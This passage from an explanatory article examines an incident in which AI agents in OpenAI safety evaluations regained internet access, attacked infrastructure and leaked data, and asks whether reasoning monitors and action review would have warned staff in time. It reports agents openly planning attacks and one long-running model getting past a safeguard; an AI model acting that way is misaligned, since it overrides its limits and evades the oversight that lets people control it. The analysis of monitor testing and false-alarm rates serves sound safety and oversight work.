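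### Would the new monitoring have given warning in time?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible because agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. A monitor could have taken two days to react and still paged the team more than a day before the leak. The agents also described their plans openly, so a program that reads their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to flag.

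But while investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding these types of behavior, and then tested the monitor on the same incident. A fair test would need an incident that played no part in the tuning. OpenAI doesn't say how much the deployed version relies on those improvements.

It also gives no false-alarm rate. Tens of thousands of agents were running in these evaluations. If the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in only 0.1% of 20,000 runs, it would send 20 false pages, which would take a responder ten hours at 30 minutes each. Staff who received that many might start dismissing them, and a page would have achieved little if they had treated it as they treated the alert of 27 June.

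Simpler safeguards might also have helped. In preliminary tests, Codex's automatic review of individual actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Such checks are still useful, even though the long-running model got past one. OpenAI also found that using its normal product harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It had left these protections, and the reasoning monitor, out of the evaluations. The monitor already covered most internal coding work, so an operator should check both how well a safeguard performs and which runs it covers.

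Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the claim about early paging. The company placed its safeguards, investigation process and planned remedies outside the scope of the independent review, and could redact anything that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that this affected some judgments in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

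### The alerts and runs that never become incidents

Incident reports begin with a failure, so they can't show how many warnings were false or how many runs ended well. Suppose a team gets 200 alerts in three months and one precedes a breach. The report will describe that alert in detail, and with hindsight the decision to continue will look careless. Whether it was careless depends partly on how closely the other 199 alerts resembled that one. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had handled before 27 June.

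The same gap makes it impossible to calculate how often long runs go wrong. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported models breaking into real systems during tests, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. But these were powerful models undergoing safety tests, some with reduced safeguards, so these incidents are weak evidence of the risk in an ordinary company's overnight loop.

An operator can collect the missing numbers by logging every alert with its time, the response and whether it proved real, then reading a random sample of the runs that had no alert. The sample has to be fairly large. If the operator finds no problems in a sample of 30, the true share of these runs with problems could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence. If the operator finds none in a sample of 300, that limit falls to about 1%.
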